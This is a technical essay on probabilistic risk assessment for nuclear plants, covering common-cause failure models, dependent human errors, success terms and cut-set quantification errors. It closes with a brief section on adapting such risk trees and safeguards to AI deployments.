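Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.0001, which is almost 11 times too low.

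Suppose the owner of the original tank adds a second trip of the same make. With one trip, the estimate was 0.0001 overflows a year. With two trips and β at 0.1, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.00108, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The second trip reduces the estimate by a factor of about nine, whereas the owner might expect a factor of a hundred, which would bring it to one in a million a year.

Shared failures account for 93 percent of the 0.00108 probability that both trips fail. Using better parts to halve the separate failures of both trips would lower that probability by only 6 percent, and adding a third identical trip would lower it by only 7 percent. Halving the shared failures would lower it by 46 percent. The owner would therefore probably do better to buy a trip of a different design, or to have different people calibrate the two trips on different days.

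### WASH-1400's geometric mean

The *Reactor Safety Study* handled common causes more crudely. Where the real system was too complicated to calculate, Rasmussen's team chose one simple model that should underestimate the probability and another that should overestimate it. They then took the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product.

The committee under Harold Lewis singled out the team's calculation of the probability that three neighboring control rods would fail to enter a boiling-water reactor. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) explains that the calculation combined two very different assumptions. The report's figures imply that a single rod fails with probability 10⁻⁴.

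| Assumption | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| The rods fail independently | 10⁻¹² |
| One time in 100 that a rod fails, all three fail | 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean of the two | 10⁻⁹ |

The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The independent model's estimate was absurdly low, yet it lowered the answer by a factor of 1,000. The team had no reason to think that the true value lay midway between the two models' estimates on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the team's answer.

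The method also gives far too much credit for extra copies of a safeguard. Suppose each safeguard fails with probability 0.01, and the two models are complete independence and complete dependence. For two safeguards the geometric mean is 0.001, which is close to the beta-factor result above only by coincidence. It falls to 0.0001 for three safeguards and 0.00001 for four, whereas the beta-factor result stays at about 0.001 however many identical copies the owner installs.

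The mistake affected the study's overall results less than the argument about it might suggest. Lewis and colleagues thought the calculation attracted so much anger because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong. For the shutdown system as a whole, they preferred an estimate by NRC staff, based on the only such failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. Workers at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system inoperable during a test. If monthly tests leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, which is four to five times the study's figure.

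Lewis and colleagues preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number when data were this sparse. They couldn't tell whether the study's core-melt estimate was too high or too low, because its weak treatment of common-cause failures lowered the estimate, while its failure to credit operators' improvisation raised it. But they were certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small.

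Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* also describes the study's risk estimate as uncertain, but with more confidence about the direction of the error. It puts the study's average risk at 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. This reassuring estimate is hard to accept now, because the meltdowns that Bridges and colleagues count happened about 18 times as often as the study predicted, although they may not all have been in the kinds of reactor the study covered.

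### Counting how many fail

The beta factor treats every shared failure as disabling the whole group, which is a weakness when there are three or more safeguards. The alpha-factor model replaces β with a set of fractions, where α₁ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly one safeguard, α₂ is the fraction that disable exactly two, and so on.

Suppose a plant has three identical pumps and tests them together. In 100 recorded failure events, one pump failed 95 times, two failed together three times and all three failed together twice, so the alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. These events include 95 + 6 + 6, or 107, individual pump failures. If each pump fails with total probability 0.01, that probability divides as follows:

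- 95/107 of it, or 0.0089, comes from failing alone
- 6/107, or 0.00056, comes from failing with one other pump, which is 0.00028 for each possible partner
- 6/107, or 0.00056, comes from all three failing together

A beta factor based on the same records would be 12/107, or about 0.11, and would assume that all the shared failures disable all three pumps. Whether that makes the estimate too high or too low depends on the success criterion:

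| What the plant needs | Failure probability, alpha factors | Failure probability, beta factor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pump of three | 0.00057 | 0.00112 |
| At least two pumps of three | 0.00164 | 0.00136 |

If one pump is enough, the beta factor overstates the failure probability by a factor of two, because many shared failures leave a pump running. If the plant needs two pumps, losing any two is a failure, and the beta factor leaves out events that disable only two.

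The fractions come from databases of past failures. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, describe the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted models, supported by an NRC database and software. Shared failures are so rare that one country's plants don't provide enough records, so several countries pool theirs through the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. In the pooled records, human actions in design or operation were the main causes of failures that disabled a whole group, ahead of manufacturing defects.

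Even a fairly long failure record leaves β uncertain. If five of 50 trip failures were shared, the best estimate of β is 0.1, but the true value could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.22. The joint failure probability for the two trips would then be between about 0.0004 and 0.0022, so assuming independence would still understate it by a factor of at least four.

Averages can also hide differences between plants. A plant that no longer lets one technician calibrate every sensor shouldn't have to use a β that includes other plants' calibration mistakes. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, examine a version of the alpha factor model that includes the causes of failures. This version needs more detail from a database that already has too few events. *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data to Support Safety and Reliability*, a report for the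 Canadian nuclear regulator (CNSC), recommends a model based on the rates at which groups of components fail together, rather than on alpha factors.

### Ten teams and one feedwater system

Analysts' own choices add to the uncertainty. In the 1980s the Joint Research Centre of the European Communities ran exercises to find out how much, and to work towards agreed procedures. According to Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, the four exercises dealt with system reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and accident sequences.

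For the common-cause exercise, the Centre chose the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how the Centre gave ten teams the same problems. Each team had to identify the dependent failures, decide how to model them and quantify them. The teams then compared and discussed their answers.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart such answers can be, even when every analyst agrees about the individual components. Take four pumps that each fail with probability 0.01, any one of which is enough:

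| Assumption | Probability that all four fail |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.00000001 |
| A tenth of failures are shared, and a fifth of those disable all four pumps | 0.0002 |
| A tenth of failures are shared, and all of those disable all four pumps | 0.001 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100,000. With the same assumption that a tenth of failures are shared, they differ by a factor of five, and this remaining difference comes from how many pumps a shared failure disables.

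Suppose the figure of one-tenth came from plants with pairs of pumps. Those records can't show how often a third or fourth pump would have kept working when a shared failure disabled the first two. An analyst who assumes that a shared failure always disables every pump gets the result in the bottom row. In *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), one participating contractor warns that errors in applying data to a system with a different number of backups can make an assessment extremely pessimistic.

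### A fire and a flood

Analysts normally use beta and alpha factors for groups of similar components, such as four pumps of one make. But a fire or flood can disable equipment of different kinds, as the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry did. Cables there ran closer together than the plant's separation rules allowed, so one fire could disable safety systems that were meant to back each other up.

The relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough for the remaining pumps to work, are a smaller example of the problem. Seven of the eleven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed together after about five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team estimated a 63 percent chance that those four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off water faster. The team assumed that the valves failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours.

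The four valves worked by compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the crew had used the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues objected that a random model made no sense for a failure with a known physical cause. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gas would have a fair chance of going 500 on the next. An analyst who had put the air tank in the fault tree would have seen that the four valves depended on it and could have calculated how long the air would last.

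The *Reactor Safety Study* did not identify fire as an important way for an accident to begin. Lewis and colleagues thought the study's method of selecting event trees could miss such causes. The study examined only trees that ordinary analysis gave an appreciable chance of ending in a core melt, but a shared cause of failure can make a dismissed tree important. Suppose a fault occurs 0.01 times a year and three safeguards each fail with probability 0.01. Multiplying these gives one accident in 100 million years, so the analyst drops the tree. But if a fire has disabled all three safeguards in one of every 1,000 faults, the real figure is about one in 100,000 years.

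A shared cause also removes the warnings that independent failures provide. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, the first two will fail together about 100 times for every time that all three do, so engineers would have many chances to notice the trouble before an accident. If a fire disables all three at once, there may be no warning before the accident.

For these reasons, Lewis and colleagues wanted plants to defend directly against the causes themselves. Their list included fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis.

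At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the outside power. The emergency diesel generators started as designed, but less than an hour later a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded the site. The water disabled most of the diesels, the switchgear that distributed their power, and the seawater pumps that carried away heat. It also flooded the batteries at some reactors. A few diesels stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear had flooded.

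Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesels kept supplying power. It was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps, and it served Units 5 and 6, which avoided core damage. If each of the other 12 had failed independently with probability 0.05, the chance of losing them all would have been about 2 in 10 million billion. The useful number was the chance of a wave higher than the wall. If such a wave came once in 1,000 years, the frequency of losing nearly all the diesels was at least 0.001 a year, and another diesel in the same basement would hardly have changed it. Higher switchgear or a watertight room could have made a large difference. (The portable equipment that US plants bought afterwards helps most if the same flood can't reach it.)

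Earthquakes are harder to model because they shake everything at once but don't necessarily break everything. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026) note in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis Using the Reed-McCann* that analysts have often assumed that components fail either independently or all together. If an earthquake breaks each of two pumps with probability 0.3, both fail with probability 0.09 under independence and 0.3 under complete dependence. But if the plant needs both pumps, it loses cooling when either one breaks, which has probability 0.51 under independence and only 0.3 under complete dependence. So assuming complete dependence is cautious only when the safeguards back each other up.

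### When one operator error follows another

Human errors also depend on each other. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events in Nuclear Power* that the *Reactor Safety Study* already allowed for this. The standard formulas for this dependence come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed at Sandia National Laboratories. An analyst estimates $p$, the probability of the second error on its own, and then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the first error.

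| Dependence | Probability of the second error, given the first | Value if p = 0.01 | Both errors, if the first also has probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The formulas are weighted averages. Under low dependence, the first error has a one in 20 chance of making the second certain; otherwise, the second error has its usual probability. The chance is one in seven under moderate dependence and one in two under high dependence.

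Even low dependence therefore limits the value of a second person. If training cut the second operator's own error rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability that the second operator errs when the first has erred would fall only from 0.0595 to 0.051. The analysts put the joint error probability of the two fuel depot operators at one in a million, but assuming low dependence raises it to about one in 20,000.

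To choose the level, analysts consider whether the same crew does both tasks, how close together the tasks are, and whether the crew gets a new cue in between, among other factors. The handbook that introduced the weights gave no documented basis for their values and recommended revising them as data arrived, but analysts still use the original ones.

The NRC has developed a newer method in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions. A crew that opens the wrong valve, for example, may have less time for the next step and more alarms to deal with. The analyst can then give a reason for the number, but still has to estimate how much harder the next step has become.

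### A floor under joint human error

The calculated probability of a long series of operator errors can be tiny even when the analyst assumes some dependence between them. Suppose an accident requires four errors, each with $p = 0.01$, and the analyst assumes low dependence between each error and the next. The probability of all four is 0.01 × 0.0595³, or about two in a million. Under independence, it would be one in 100 million.

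NRC guidance suggests that the joint probability of all the human errors in a sequence should not go below about 10⁻⁵ unless the analyst can justify it. The guidance cites an operator's heart attack as an example of what the usual methods leave out. Analysts often treat the 10⁻⁵ limit as absolute, though some have lowered it to 10⁻⁶.

Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) set out the arguments in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, a paper based on work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies. Risk software discards combinations with very low probabilities, so if an analyst has wrongly assumed independence, the software can drop an important accident before a reviewer sees it. The quality of dependence analysis also varies widely across the industry, and the models leave out some influences on a crew, such as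 a poor safety culture or a string of distractions. One review of 35 events at nuclear plants found that most included six to 12 small failures, none serious alone.

However, applying a floor to each combination of errors can count the same cause more than once. Presley and colleagues give an example with two combinations of three errors, both following the same initiating event. With a floor of 10⁻⁵ on each, the joint error probabilities add up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. But if the floor stands for a heart attack that would cause both combinations, the right total is 10⁻⁵. With 50 such combinations, the model would count one heart attack 50 times.

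The floor may also give a sequence with two chances to recover the same value as one with five, so the owner can no longer use the ranking to see where training would help. Nobody has enough evidence to choose between floors of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, yet the choice can determine the result. For a fault that happens 0.1 times a year, these floors give one accident in a million years or one in ten million. A floor seems more useful as a signal to look again for missed dependence than as an automatic replacement for the calculated figure.

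EPRI's newer method, published in final form in 2025, treats dependent human errors much like common-cause failures. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) explain in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* that the analyst groups the operator actions that one misunderstanding could defeat and writes a short account of how that would happen. The analyst then adds a single event for the group to the fault tree and connects it to each action through an OR gate, so all the actions fail if the misunderstanding occurs. This replaces a search through thousands of combinations of errors.

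If the crew's chances of misjudging the situation are within about a factor of ten of each other for all the actions, the analyst can use the lowest one for the group. Otherwise, the analyst estimates the group's probability separately. When no other explanation for a joint failure seems likely, the method still includes a probability that the crew works on the wrong problem. This is 5 × 10⁻⁴ if there is less than an hour to recover and 5 × 10⁻⁵ if there is more, since with more time extra staff may arrive and correct the mistake.

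The method keeps a floor, but models it as a single event that appears alongside almost every operator action. The algebra of a fault tree counts a repeated event only once, so this should stop the model from multiplying the heart attacks. Thornsbury and colleagues report that peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in April 2026, but wanted better documentation of how analysts identify the groups. The reviewers also suggested more testing for hazards such as earthquakes.

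### Copies of the same program

Software is an extreme case of common-cause failure. Two pumps of the same make wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and normally respond to the same input in the same way. The beta factor for a programming error can therefore be close to 1.

In *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures for High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study this problem for the digital systems that shut down a reactor. Their example has four separate channels, each with processors that compare measurements with a safety limit. In the basic design, all four channels run the same program. In the alternative, channels A and C run one program and channels B and D run another.

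Suppose a program fails to respond to a dangerous condition with probability 0.0001, and any two working channels are enough to shut the reactor down. Ignoring hardware failures, the results are:

| Design | Probability that the shutdown fails |
|---|---|
| Four channels, one program | 0.0001 |
| Two programs that share 10 percent of their failures | 0.00001 |
| Two programs that fail independently | 0.00000001 |

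The numbers in this paragraph are my own. If every channel runs the same program, three extra channels give no protection against a programming error, though they still protect against broken hardware. A second program reduces the probability of failure by a factor of ten if the two programs share a tenth of their failures, and by a factor of 10,000 if they share none. Most of the credit for the second program therefore depends on β, the fraction of failures the two share, which is very hard to measure.

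Safety programs fail too rarely to supply much data, so Bao and colleagues estimate β by scoring the design on factors such as input similarity, testing, and safety culture and training. They also trace which errors could affect both programs. They present their results as a demonstration, based on limited design information and test data. Until someone can check such scores against real failures, the scores are structured judgment, much like the THERP weights.

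Bao and colleagues call diversity the main defense against common-cause failures, but caution that it makes a system more complex and may not remove every shared source of error. For example, if the specification gives the wrong safety limit, two teams can each implement it correctly and both programs will still let the reactor run past the point where it should have shut down.

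## How the calculation treats safeguards that worked

Most accident sequences include both safeguards that worked and safeguards that failed, as the dominant path did in Zio's example of the cracked cooling circuit. The safeguards that worked change the calculation in two ways.

A safeguard that worked rules out some explanations for why others failed. If two pumps run on the same power supply and one is working, a dead power supply can't be the reason the other has stopped.

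The calculation for each accident sequence includes a factor called the success term, which is the probability that the safeguards shown as working on that sequence did work. If a single safeguard fails with probability 0.001, the success term is 0.999, and rounding it to one makes the estimate for the sequence only 0.1 percent too high. If the safeguard fails with probability 0.3, the success term is 0.7, and rounding it to one makes the estimate 43 percent too high.

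The error grows when several safeguards worked. If $n$ independent safeguards each fail with probability $q$, rounding makes the sequence too high by a factor of $1/(1-q)^n$:

| Failure probability of each safeguard | One safeguard worked | Three worked | Five worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

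Omitting a safeguard that fails on the sequence causes the most error when that safeguard is very reliable. Rounding a success probability to 1 matters most for unreliable safeguards. Pumps and valves are usually reliable enough on an ordinary day that the rounding makes little difference, but a strong earthquake can raise the failure probability of many of them to 0.3 or more.

### Sequence 4 in the Idaho example

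Three analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, Knudsen, Smith and Calley (2022), in *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Its basic failures have letters for names. In the fourth sequence of the event tree, the first safeguard works and the second and third fail:

- The first safeguard fails if A fails, if C fails, or if B and D both fail.
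- The second fails if C fails, or if B and E both fail.
- The third fails if F fails, or if D and G both fail.

The second and third safeguards can each fail in two ways, which gives four combinations. The analyst checks each combination against the list of failures that would disable the first safeguard, and deletes any that contains an item on the list. Knudsen and colleagues call this the delete-term technique. It is the default in SAPHIRE, the risk software that NRC analysts use.

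| Failures that disable the second and third safeguards | Kept or deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C and F | Deleted | C alone would disable the first safeguard |
| C, D and G | Deleted | C alone would disable the first safeguard |
| B, E and F | Kept | The first safeguard can still work |
| B, D, E and G | Deleted | B and D together would disable the first safeguard |

Knudsen and colleagues give every basic failure a probability of 0.3 and set the frequency of the initiating event at one a year. The four combinations together would occur 0.132 times a year. The one that remains, B with E and F, occurs 0.3³, or 0.027, times a year, and standard practice ends the calculation there.

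The calculation still omits the success term, the probability that the first safeguard works. Since B has failed, the first safeguard works only if A, C and D all work, which has probability 0.7³, or 0.343. The exact frequency of the sequence is 0.027 × 0.343, or 0.0093 a year. Standard practice gives a frequency almost three times the exact one, and an analyst who also skipped the deletions would get one 14 times the exact one.

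Unlike the success term, the deletions still matter when equipment is reliable. If every basic failure had a probability of 0.001, the success term would be 0.997, which is close enough to 1 to leave out. But leaving C and F on the list would make the sequence's frequency about 1,000 times too high. The total frequency would hardly change, because the failure of C also leads to damage on another branch, where the model already counts it at a much higher frequency. But the analyst would badly misjudge what causes sequence 4.

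The technique assumes that a component stays in one state throughout the sequence. This is only an approximation, because safeguards usually act one after another and a component's state can change between them. For example, a water tank can supply one pump for an hour and be empty when the next pump needs it. An analyst who ruled out an empty tank because the first pump had worked would leave a possible accident out of the model.

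Two other sequences in the example end in damage. In sequence 5, the first safeguard fails, and there are no successes to account for. In sequence 2, the first two safeguards work and another fails, because either H has failed or both E and I have.

| Sequence | Standard practice, per year | Exact result, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0093 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Total | 0.944 | 0.710 |

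(The figures don't sum exactly because of rounding.) Standard practice overestimates the total by a third, nearly all of it from sequence 2. Since the initiating event happens once a year, standard practice also leaves only 0.056 harmless outcomes a year, when the true figure is about 0.29.

### The upper bound and the decision diagram

Once analysts have a list of cut sets, they need the probability that at least one of them occurs. Simply adding their probabilities counts the cases where two occur together twice. Most risk software therefore uses the minimal cut set upper bound. If the cut sets have probabilities $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, it is

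$$1 - (1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_n).$$

The upper bound would be exact if the cut sets were independent, but they often share components. For the four combinations in sequence 4 before the deletions, adding the probabilities gives 0.152, the upper bound gives 0.145, and the exact answer is 0.132. C appears in two of the combinations, so when C fails, both become more likely. They therefore occur together more often than independent combinations would, and the upper bound subtracts too little for this overlap.

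A binary decision diagram avoids the problem. It is a chart in which each branch point represents one component, with one line for failure and one for success. Every path through the chart ends in 1 if the accident sequence occurs and 0 if it doesn't. No two paths can happen together, because they split at a component that failed on one and worked on the other, so analysts can add their probabilities.

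In sequence 2, A and C must both work, since either would disable the first safeguard. Three paths then lead to damage:

- B works and H fails: 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.1029
- B and H work, but E and I fail: 0.7⁴ × 0.3² = 0.0216
- B fails, D and E work, and H fails: 0.7⁴ × 0.3² = 0.0216

The total is 0.146, the exact result in the table. Knudsen and colleagues got 0.193 when they applied the upper bound to the same sequence with all the successes written into the cut sets. Including the successes worsens the overlap between cut sets, because the success of A and C then appears in every one.

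The upper bound can fall below the exact probability when the cut sets include successes. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018), in *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, show this with a small system that fails if C fails, if X and A both fail, or if X works and B fails. Analysts use this kind of logic when a success criterion changes with the type of accident. If each component fails with probability 0.2, the exact probability of system failure is 0.36, but the upper bound gives 0.355, which is slightly too low. X can't both fail and work, so two of the cut sets never overlap, but the formula subtracts an overlap for them anyway.

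### A correction for plant models

Writing every success into every cut set is practical only for small models, because in a plant model the list of cut sets would become too long to solve. Knudsen and colleagues instead keep the delete-term technique and multiply each sequence by one extra number, which they calculate separately.

For sequence 4, a fault tree for the failure of the first safeguard gives a failure probability of 0.554. Subtracting this from one gives a success term of 0.446, and multiplying the frequency of the surviving combination by that term gives 0.012 a year. If several safeguards worked, the fault tree covers the failure of any of them. With this correction, the total for the example is 0.723 a year, about 2 percent above the exact result.

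The remaining error comes from ignoring what has already failed on the branch. The first safeguard works with probability 0.446 in general, but only 0.343 when B has failed, because it then can't tolerate a failure of D. If the basic failures are independent, this simplification can only make the estimate for the sequence too high, since a component failure that helps to disable one safeguard can't make another more likely to work.

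The success term needs an exact calculation because the analyst finds it by subtracting the failure probability from one, so overestimating failure underestimates success. In sequence 2, the upper bound gives a failure probability of 0.594 when the exact figure is 0.585. This reduces the success term from 0.415 to 0.406 and lowers the accident estimate. Knudsen and colleagues therefore use a decision diagram to calculate the term. They also had to move part of the work to a spreadsheet with more digits, because if the software rounds a failure probability of 0.99999 to 1, the success term becomes zero and the whole sequence disappears from the model.

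Knudsen and colleagues also avoid counting a success twice. Under standard practice, SAPHIRE already includes a safeguard's success in the cut sets when the safeguard's fault tree consists of a single event, so they switch off all such successes before multiplying by the extra number. Otherwise, a safeguard that works with probability 0.7 would contribute 0.49, and the result for the sequence would be 30 percent too low.

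They then tried the method on a detailed plant model, for losses of outside power and for earthquakes. The figures are accidents per million years:

| Initiating events | Method | Upper bound | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | Standard practice | 0.633 | 0.606 |
| Loss of outside power | With the correction | 0.627 | 0.600 |
| Earthquakes | Standard practice | 8.28 | 5.23 |
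| Earthquakes | With the correction | 6.44 | 4.03 |

For loss of power, the correction lowers the result by about 1 percent, and Knudsen and colleagues conclude that it isn't worth the effort. The small effect is a little surprising, since they had chosen these events partly because grid recovery and the turbine-driven pump have high failure probabilities. SAPHIRE already includes single-event successes, which may partly explain it.

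For earthquakes, the correction cuts the decision-diagram total by 23 percent, from 5.23 to 4.03. Replacing the upper bound with a decision diagram has a larger effect, lowering the standard result by 37 percent with no change to the success terms.

The 23 percent is less general than it looks. Knudsen and colleagues divide earthquakes into six bins by the peak acceleration of the ground, measured against gravity (g):

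| Peak acceleration | Standard practice, per million years | With the correction, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 g | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.39 g | 0.212 | 0.209 |
| 0.61 g | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| 0.87 g | 1.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.22 g | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 2.12 g | 0.228 | 0.228 |

The 0.87 g bin accounts for about 94 percent of the reduction, while the other five bins together fall by only 2 percent. A small effect makes sense at both ends of the table, because the safeguards are reliable in weak earthquakes, and in very strong ones so much has failed that the main sequences may contain few successes. But Knudsen and colleagues don't explain why the 0.87 g bin drops by two-thirds when its neighbors change by only 2 or 3 percent. An analyst would want to know which sequences caused that drop before expecting a similar reduction at another plant.

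### Can we trust PRA?

Until the early 2000s, nobody could check how far these shortcuts distorted a large model, because all the available software relied on them. In *Can we trust PRA?*, Epstein and Rauzy (2005) built decision diagrams for every sequence of a large nuclear model and compared the exact results with the standard ones. The standard results were too high in many cases and too low in some.

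Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, a version of the same paper posted online, trace the problem to three shortcuts:

- The software adds the cut sets or uses the upper bound. If any three failures out of six cause an accident, and each has probability 0.1, adding the 20 cut sets gives 0.02, while the exact answer is 0.0159.
- It discards cut sets below a cutoff, which analysts call truncation. If it keeps 1,000 cut sets of 10⁻⁹ and drops a million of 10⁻¹¹, the discarded ones add up to ten times the ones it keeps.
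- It handles successes with "various recipes more or less mathematically justified".

Truncation makes the estimate too low, while adding overlapping cut sets and rounding success terms make it too high. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on the model. Epstein and Rauzy cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from a single test case, but thought theirs was enough to justify a warning.

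Epstein presented the comparison to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in October 2007. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007), the model covered loss of outside power at a Japanese plant and had 181 sequences. Compared with the exact values, the standard method underestimated 53 sequences, nine of them by more than half, and overestimated the other 128. It also ranked the sequences in a different order.

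Committee members questioned how much this mattered. John Stetkar established that the software had been discarding cut sets below a fixed cutoff. He asked whether the largest errors, of 100 to 300 percent, were in very rare sequences near that cutoff, where they would have little effect on the total. Epstein couldn't remember. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, objected that nobody in risk assessment cares whether a result is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵.

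Ken Canavan of EPRI, whose software many US plants use, said that analysts in the 1970s could not have run the calculation without the approximations. He agreed that better methods were worth developing, since plants now base more decisions on the models. But owners had spent millions of dollars on those models, and he wanted gradual improvement.

Some of Epstein's own evidence supported the skeptics. In one of the NRC's plant models, many sequences had the wrong value, some too high and some too low, yet the total core-damage frequency was almost the same as the exact one. Epstein called this fortuitous and said there was no mathematical reason for the totals to agree. But in a model of the Seabrook plant's service water system, the usual estimate was about ten times too low.

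These errors, like omitted safeguards, matter most to an owner deciding what to fix first. Errors that cancel each other out may do no harm if a regulator only wants to know whether the total meets a target.

### Exact answers from incomplete lists

*Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Nusbaumer, 2007), a doctoral thesis based on later work at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, converted one complete sequence into a decision diagram with about 3,650 basic events and more than 1.5 million branch points. The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order in which the components appear, and finding the best order is one of the hardest kinds of problem in computing. Nusbaumer found that the standard method was accurate for accidents that begin with ordinary equipment failures. It failed in two cases where probabilities are much higher: external events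 such as earthquakes, and the later stages of an accident, when radioactive material may escape.

A full diagram for every sequence is still impractical for many plants, so commercial software makes the list of cut sets in the usual way and builds a diagram from it. When Zvoncek and Nusbaumer tried this on the whole Leibstadt model in 2018, the calculated core-damage frequency at full power fell by 33.5 percent, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. It fell by about 5 percent for accidents that began with pipe breaks or other internal faults and by 43 percent for those that began with earthquakes. The shortcuts fail in other cases too. With the reactor shut down, the calculated frequency of damage from fires inside the plant fell by 66 percent, mainly because safety equipment is often out for maintenance then and some human errors are likely.

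Zvoncek and Nusbaumer changed the success terms and the formula at the same time, so their figures don't show how much each contributed. Their estimate also fell as they put more of the list into the diagram, and it was still falling when they ran out of memory at 97.5 percent.

Epstein had warned the committee about this hybrid method. An exact calculation of a shortened list gives the lowest answer of the three methods, because it removes the overestimate that might have offset the discarded cut sets. It can therefore be the least accurate method if truncation has removed much of the risk. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer guarded against this with a very low cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴ a year. A million discarded cut sets just below that cutoff would add only 10⁻⁸ a year, or about 1 percent of their total, though a much larger number would matter.

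The developers of the software used at Leibstadt were still working on the problem in July 2026. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, explain that the program puts the most important cut sets into a diagram and uses the upper bound for the rest. After a strong earthquake, so many cut sets are likely that the rest is no longer negligible. If the list also contains events that exclude each other, such as maintenance on two pumps that a plant never services together, the program has to add the probabilities of the two parts. For example, if the diagram gives a core-damage probability of 0.6 and the rest gives 0.3, the total is 0.9 when the parts are added, compared with 0.72 when they are treated as independent.

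To solve this, they bundle the leftover cut sets into modules and insert each module at the right place in the diagram. This keeps the exclusions and avoids the addition. They demonstrate the method with algebra, but the paper doesn't cover how to treat success terms.

Bäckström and colleagues concede that precision matters less for the strongest earthquakes. If the core melts in 80 percent of them, assuming that it always melts makes the estimate only 25 percent too high. But an owner could not use such a model to choose between reinforcing a water tank and a battery rack, because neither would appear to make any difference.

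## Safeguards in risk trees for AI deployments

Analysts began drawing risk diagrams for artificial intelligence (AI) before many AI accidents had happened. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to map how an AI far more intelligent than people could cause a disaster. Several newer models add numbers, mostly for cases in which people misuse AI, for example to break into a company's computers.

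An attack model branches on whether each of the attacker's steps succeeds, rather than on whether each safeguard works, as in an event tree. A step succeeds when the defenses against it fail, so the analyst's estimate of its chance of success can already account for a defense that the model doesn't name. An analyst who adds that defense later may count it twice.

### Likelihood in broad bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns the nuclear industry's risk assessment method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors trace how a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Because there are few past disasters to learn from, they choose a broad likelihood band instead of an exact probability.

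*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) summarizes the likelihood calculation as a product of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if somebody misuses it. The last two are each conditional on the preceding event, so multiplying the three doesn't assume that the events are independent.

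But the formula has no separate factor for safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous requests can only lower the second probability, and a bank's fraud checks can only lower the third. If one assessor assumes the AI has its filter and another assumes it doesn't, readers can learn why their estimates differ only from the assessors' notes. This is a good reason to require the notes. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about a mitigation may invalidate a whole assessment.

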